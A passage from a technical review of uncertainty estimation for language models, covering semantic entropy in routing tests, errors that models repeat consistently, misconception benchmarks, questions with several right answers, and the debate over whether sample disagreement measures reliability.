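A limit on response length can also distort the labels. In Cochran's main experiment, 36% of Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning chains on MATH-500 hit the 600-token limit before finishing. Raising the limit to 1,280 tokens cut this to 3.2% and slightly strengthened the correlation with the total fall, so the unfinished chains probably didn't cause that correlation. But a longer-reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got only 34% of GSM8K right, which Cochran attributes to the limit rather than the model's ability.

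### Controls from a test of routing

A router sends easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a larger model. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested whether a router could use discrete semantic entropy, computed from ten answers by the small model, to choose which questions to send to the larger one.

On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, entropy seemed to measure little beyond how hard the problem looked. It predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830, but multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations gave 0.839 without running a model. In a second run, entropy reached 0.867 and the formula 0.830.

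On GSM8K, with Gemma 3 models of 1 and 12 billion parameters, entropy reached an AUROC of 0.871 and difficulty only 0.649. Difficulty here was the number of calculation lines in the reference solution, which wouldn't be available to a real router. On a separate sample of 150 questions, the AUROCs were similar, at 0.863 and 0.621. Without the comparison with difficulty, entropy's results would have looked equally good on the two benchmarks.

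In the GSM8K test, Pishehvar and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, which may have cut off many solutions. Their larger model got only 48% of the problems right, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B got 83% right with reasoning in Ou and colleagues' tests. If solutions were cut off, entropy was partly predicting which problems their small model would fail to finish. The small model's scored answer was also the majority answer from the same ten samples used to compute entropy, although the router would return that answer too.

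Pishehvar and colleagues recommend several other controls:

- **State what the signal should predict.** Entropy's AUROC was 0.871 for whether the small model was wrong, but 0.734 for whether the larger model would correct it. When both models fail, the small model can be just as uncertain, but passing the question on doesn't help.
- **Allow for questions of middling difficulty.** Passing a question on helps least when it is so easy that both models succeed or so hard that both fail. Ranking questions by difficulty therefore predicted poorly whether the larger model would help, with an AUROC of 0.522. A stricter baseline uses the share of other questions of similar difficulty on which it helped. The researchers advise comparing a signal with whichever baseline does better.
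- **Check how much a perfect router could gain.** Compared with always using the larger model, a router gains accuracy only on questions that the small model gets right and the larger one gets wrong. These were 8.8% of the GSM8K questions but only 2.1% of the arithmetic problems.
- **Compare with random routing at the same cost.** When the router passed on 56% of GSM8K questions, accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 43.5% when it chose the same number at random.
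- **Count every sample.** Suppose an answer from the larger model costs 12 times as much as one from the small model, roughly the ratio of their sizes. Ten samples plus a 56% chance of using the larger model cost 10 + 0.56 × 12, or 16.7 units, while always using the larger model costs 12. With five samples and a similar share passed on, the cost fell to 11.6 units and accuracy was 52.0%, still above the larger model's 48.4%.

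A test on PopQA had a marking bug. The program searched only the last sentence of each response for the right answer, so it missed answers that came earlier. The bug produced no error message, so the models just looked weak. On a small sample, fixing it raised the larger model's measured accuracy from 12% to 28%.

### Features of a sound test

A test that avoids these problems would have five features:

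1. **A separate scored answer.** The tester generates it with the settings that the finished system will use and leaves it out of the samples that measure uncertainty. If the system returns a majority answer, the tester can score that answer but should say that it shares samples with the score.
2. **Checked labels.** People mark a sample of answers from each model and dataset, and the tester compares the estimators' AUROCs under the human and automated marks. In Ilia and Aziz's experiment, 100 answers per combination were enough to separate good judges from poor ones. A count of unfinished responses would show how many "wrong" answers simply ran out of room.
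3. **A control for length.** The results include the AUROC of length alone, along with each estimator's performance before and after adjusting for length.
4. **Intervals that reflect the design.** If there are several answers per question, the tester resamples whole questions, because answers to the same question are not independent. To compare two estimators, the useful interval is the one for the difference between them on the same questions. Resampling questions still misses the randomness of generation. When Pishehvar and colleagues drew new answers to the same 96 arithmetic problems, entropy's AUROC changed by 0.037.
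5. **Results by difficulty.** The tester reports AUROC among questions of similar difficulty and compares the estimator with difficulty alone. If the measure of difficulty is the model's own accuracy, it should come from separate runs. A score meant to choose between answers also needs an AUROC calculated within each question.

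## Consistent errors and legitimate disagreement

Even with perfect clustering, disagreement among samples is not the same thing as error. A model may repeat one wrong answer every time, or a question may have several right answers. Here is an example of each, with ten samples per question:

| Question | Sampled answers | Right | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
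| Name one component of the fire triangle. | Heat 4, fuel 3, oxygen 3 | 10 of 10 | 1.09 |

Suppose a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. When asked to name one thing a fire needs, it sometimes says heat, sometimes fuel and sometimes oxygen, all of which are right. Its answers to the second question vary more, so a system that withheld the more uncertain answer would withhold a right answer and give the wrong one.

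### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well uncertainty scores find errors that don't vary. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. They then compared right answers with consistent errors in one test and with inconsistent errors in another. These are average AUROCs for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on SciQ and TriviaQA:

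| Score | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The low figure for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If every consistent error and 92% of right answers score zero, then 92% of the pairs are ties and the rest are in the wrong order, which gives an AUROC of 0.46. The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee that those scores will fail. All of them did worse on consistent errors, but the probes still did much better than chance.

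The probes in the table were trained on labelled answers to one dataset and tested on the other. The last row adds another probe, which uses the internal state of a second model that is given the same answer. This helps because models often differ in which errors they make consistently. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error.

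Some of the gain comes from using a stronger model. When Tan and colleagues added Llama-3.1-70B, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ rose from 0.825 to 0.879, using probes trained on that dataset. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone reached 0.874.

Larger models don't seem to make fewer consistent errors. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

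### Certain errors about facts a model knows

Some consistent errors come from missing or false knowledge, but others occur on questions that the model can answer correctly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, separated the two in three steps, using Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B:

1. They asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5, with three solved examples in the prompt. Six right answers counted as knowledge and none as missing knowledge. They set aside the 3% to 5% of questions in between.
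2. They asked the known questions again with a different prompt, such as one that began "Could you help me with some tricky question?". A wrong answer now counted as a hallucination despite knowledge.
3. They measured the model's certainty in the wrong answer, using the probability of its first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, or semantic entropy. An answer counted as certain if it passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

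Between 9% and 43% of hallucinations despite knowledge were made with high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the share was 11% for the base version of Mistral on TriviaQA and 31% for the instruction-trained version on Natural Questions.

These are shares of a small group of errors. On Natural Questions, base Mistral could answer 31% of the questions correctly, but it got about 9% of those wrong after an ordinary change of prompt. Semantic entropy indicated high certainty in 20% of these errors, or about 0.6% of all questions. This figure excludes high-certainty errors on questions the model could not answer correctly, which sampling would also miss. Errors caused by a popular misconception the model has learned would usually fall into that excluded group.

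Simhi and colleagues checked the knowledge test by steering, which shifts a model's internal state towards the pattern typical of right answers. Steering can't add a missing fact, so it should help mainly when the model already knows the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors where the model knew the answer and 5% to 7% of the errors where it didn't. This difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although most errors of both kinds remained.

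For the Mistral models, Simhi and colleagues also found that more hallucinations were certain when they calculated semantic entropy from answers sampled at temperature 0.5 instead of 1. They don't explain why, but it is probably because less probable answers appear less often at a lower temperature. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1 at T = 1, ten samples will all give the wrong answer 35% of the time, compared with 88% at T = 0.5.

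A higher temperature can reveal the right answer only if the model gives it some probability. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.999 at T = 1, ten samples will all give that answer 99% of the time.

### A test built from common misconceptions

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions based on misconceptions, is a hard test for any method that relies on disagreement between samples. A popular false belief can appear often in the text a model learns from, so the model may give it a high probability and repeat it in every sample. Disagreement can even be a good sign here, if the model sometimes gives the right answer instead of the popular one.

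Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared scores based on a model's output with probes of its internal state. These are the AUROCs on TruthfulQA:

| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The probes have an advantage over semantic entropy because they learn from TruthfulQA answers labelled right or wrong, while semantic entropy uses no labels. They could also learn what misconceptions in this dataset look like, although they couldn't memorise the test questions because Cho and colleagues kept all the answers to each question in the same split.

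The probes also use the answer they are scoring. Cho and colleagues gave the model prewritten right and wrong answers and trained each probe on the internal state at the last token. Semantic entropy gives only one score per question, so P(True) is a fairer comparison because it also scores a particular answer. P(True) did badly too, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the misconceptions.

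On ordinary questions, the advantage nearly disappeared. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and FEVER (fact checking). A simple method that measures whether the model's internal state for an answer is closer to the average for right answers or for wrong ones reached 0.91 to 0.97.

The probes' performance also depended heavily on their training data. When Cho and colleagues trained the probes only on TruthfulQA and tested them on those three other datasets, the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets at once raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-trained models, but barely helped for the GPT-2 models.

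None of this shows how well the probes would judge answers that a model writes itself. Tan and colleagues tested this, and their probes had lower AUROCs on consistent errors, averaging 0.75 across datasets and 0.81 within a single dataset. These figures are better estimates of what a trained probe might add in practice, though they come from small models and short answers.

### Questions with several right answers

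Using the matched questions described in the first section, Goloburda and colleagues showed that uncertainty scores get worse when several answers are right. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical explanation in *The Illusion of Certainty*.

They compare the model's distribution over meanings, p, with a true distribution, p*:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true answers, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. The second, which they call epistemic uncertainty, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions.

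If only one answer is right, the first term is zero and the second is −ln of the probability that the model gives that answer. High entropy then always means high epistemic uncertainty. For example, if no answer has a probability above 0.4, the right answer's probability is at most 0.4, so the second term is at least −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

Low entropy is less conclusive, because the model may have put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that this can't happen often if the model is good on average. Suppose −ln p averages 0.3, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and the model gives its top answer at least 95% probability on 80% of the questions. For each confident error, −ln p is at least −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, so confident errors can occur on at most 10% of all questions, or one in eight of those answered confidently.

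Neither result holds when several answers are right. Suppose a model is asked to name a princess in *Frozen* and answers Elsa half the time and Anna the other half. Its entropy is 0.69 nats, and it makes no mistakes. A model that is asked which KRAS variant sotorasib targets and splits its answers evenly between G12C and G12D has the same entropy but is wrong half the time. No formula that uses only the cluster probabilities can distinguish these cases.

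To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distributions from how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. For the fire triangle they counted heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times. They used 468 questions from MAQA, a set of questions with several answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA. The results below are averages over six models. They work like AUROCs, but measure how often a score correctly ranks two questions by epistemic uncertainty:

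| Score | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Feeding an earlier answer back | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Probe (small neural network) | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many scores ranked epistemic uncertainty backwards. Entropy there is high for a model that has learned all the answers, but may be low for a model that has learned only one of them.

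However, this measure of epistemic uncertainty can be high even when a model is always right. If a model answers "heat" 98% of the time, and "fuel" and "oxygen" 1% of the time each, all its answers are correct. Its entropy is only 0.11 nats, but its divergence from the Wikipedia shares is about 1.9 nats, so it counts as highly uncertain on this test. For someone who needs one correct component, the low entropy is the better guide.

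Goloburda and colleagues marked answers as right or wrong instead, and semantic entropy remained more useful. The two results suggest that when a question has several right answers, semantic entropy predicts errors less well and is nearly useless for judging whether a model knows the full range of answers.

### Attempts to separate the two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently. Aichberger and colleagues treat semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, meaning the randomness in one model's output. Tomov and colleagues test it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty and reserve "aleatoric" for the spread of true answers. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that the two-way split is too limited for systems that interact with users.

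**Clarifying the question.** One approach is to write out the possible readings of a question, sample answers to each, and divide the entropy into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy within readings + difference between readings

Suppose half of a model's answers to the question about the most common rock in the Earth's crust are granite and half are basalt, for an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the model always answers granite when the question specifies the continents and basalt when it specifies the ocean floor, the entropy within each reading is zero and the ambiguity explains all the disagreement. If the answers still split evenly for each reading, the ambiguity explains none of the disagreement and the model probably lacks the fact.

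This works only if the program finds the right readings, and in Nahum and colleagues' tests, the lists of readings were weak predictors of ambiguity. Clarification also can't help with the fire triangle question, because that question is already clear. Tomov and colleagues make the same point about questions of this kind.

Rephrasing a question should not change which answers are right, so if a model's answers change systematically with the wording, that suggests its knowledge is unstable. Rephrasing can also expose some consistent errors, since the cases in *HACK* where models hallucinated despite knowing the answer appeared only after the prompt changed.

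But high-certainty hallucinations persist across prompts more than hallucinations in general do. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of prompts on Natural Questions and measured what share of the high-certainty hallucinations produced under either prompt were produced under both. When certainty was judged by semantic entropy, the average share was 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for random groups of hallucinations of the same size. Most were therefore high-certainty hallucinations under only one of the two prompts, so rewording a prompt a few times could catch some of them.

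Inv-Entropy, the rephrasing method described earlier, had high AUROCs on TriviaQA and SciQ. Questions in these datasets normally have one right answer, so the results don't show whether the method can distinguish uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to a question having several right answers.

**Feeding an earlier answer back.** Another method adds one of the model's earlier answers to the prompt and asks the question again. A model that knows several right answers should keep roughly the same probabilities, while a model that is guessing should be more easily swayed. Mutual information measures how much the second answer depends on the first:

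I = sum_(a,b) P(a,b) ln[P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose a model answers a question with A or B equally often, then answers it again. If the second response is still evenly split between A and B whatever the first was, the mutual information between the two responses is zero. If the second response repeats the first 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.37 nats.

However, models also respond to suggestions for other reasons. A model may repeat an answer in the prompt even when it would answer correctly without it, or avoid "heat" because the prompt already mentions it. Tomov and colleagues consider the method's assumptions unrealistic. In their test, it did no better than semantic entropy overall, even though its designers intended it for questions with several answers.

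*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh et al., 2026) adds disagreement between models to disagreement among one model's samples. In tests of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers, the sum was a better basis for deciding when to withhold an answer than disagreement among one model's samples alone. Disagreement between models also flagged confident failures that could not be detected from a single model's samples.

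That fits Tan and colleagues' finding that consistent errors often differ between models. But comparing models doesn't help when a question has several right answers. If one model always answers "heat", another "fuel" and a third "oxygen", they disagree completely and are all correct. Tomov and colleagues tested the four scores in the table, and disagreement among three models was the best on TriviaQA and the worst on MAQA and AmbigQA.

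### The dispute over disagreement and reliability

The title of a 2026 position paper by Hoche, Corlay and colleagues states the main objection: *Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*. A semantic score is calculated from sampled answers, without any outside check on whether they are true. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia, ten answers of "Sydney" therefore get the same score as ten of "Canberra". Drawing more samples doesn't reveal the error if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

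*Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applies the criticism to most current uncertainty methods. It calls using them a category error, because they measure whether a model's answers are consistent instead of whether they are correct. It warns that these methods can't detect confident hallucinations and may give users a false sense of safety.

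Comparing answers more accurately doesn't solve the problem of consistent errors. The encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained to recognise matching facts also groups identical false answers together, as it should. A faulty entailment model might give ten paraphrases of "Sydney" an uncertainty score above zero, but a perfect comparison would always give them zero.

The best reply is that Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy only for confabulations, the arbitrary errors that can change from one sample to the next. A misconception that the model repeats every time is outside that definition. Tan and colleagues' results fit this narrower purpose, with an average AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors.

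The criticism is right about what the scores measure, but the scores may still help predict errors. Tomov and colleagues' proof shows why disagreement should predict errors when a question has one right answer and the model is usually right. The reply defends semantic entropy as a detector of confabulations, but not as a general test of truth. A user who sees ten matching answers can't tell whether they are correct or a repeated mistake.

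An example shows what this means in practice. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and make 60 consistent errors, but the stronger model makes fewer inconsistent ones. For both models, all the samples agree on 90% of the questions they get right:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overall | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong when the samples disagree | 64% | 31% |
| Wrong when the samples agree | 7.7% | 6.9% |

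Disagreement among sampled answers is a useful warning for both models. The stronger model makes half as many errors overall, but its unanimous answers are barely more likely to be correct than the weaker model's. If consistent errors stay as common while other errors become rarer, as Tan and colleagues found, agreement will add less and less assurance.

Semantic entropy is still useful for choosing which answers to check or look up, provided the questions have one short right answer and the model's errors vary between samples. Low entropy is a poor reason to skip a check where a repeated mistake would be serious or misconceptions are common. Those cases require evidence from outside the model, such as a reliable document.

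When a question allows several answers, disagreement among the samples is by itself a weak reason to withhold an answer. A system could instead show the answers as options, or ask what the user meant if the question is ambiguous. It would still need to check each option, since some may be wrong.
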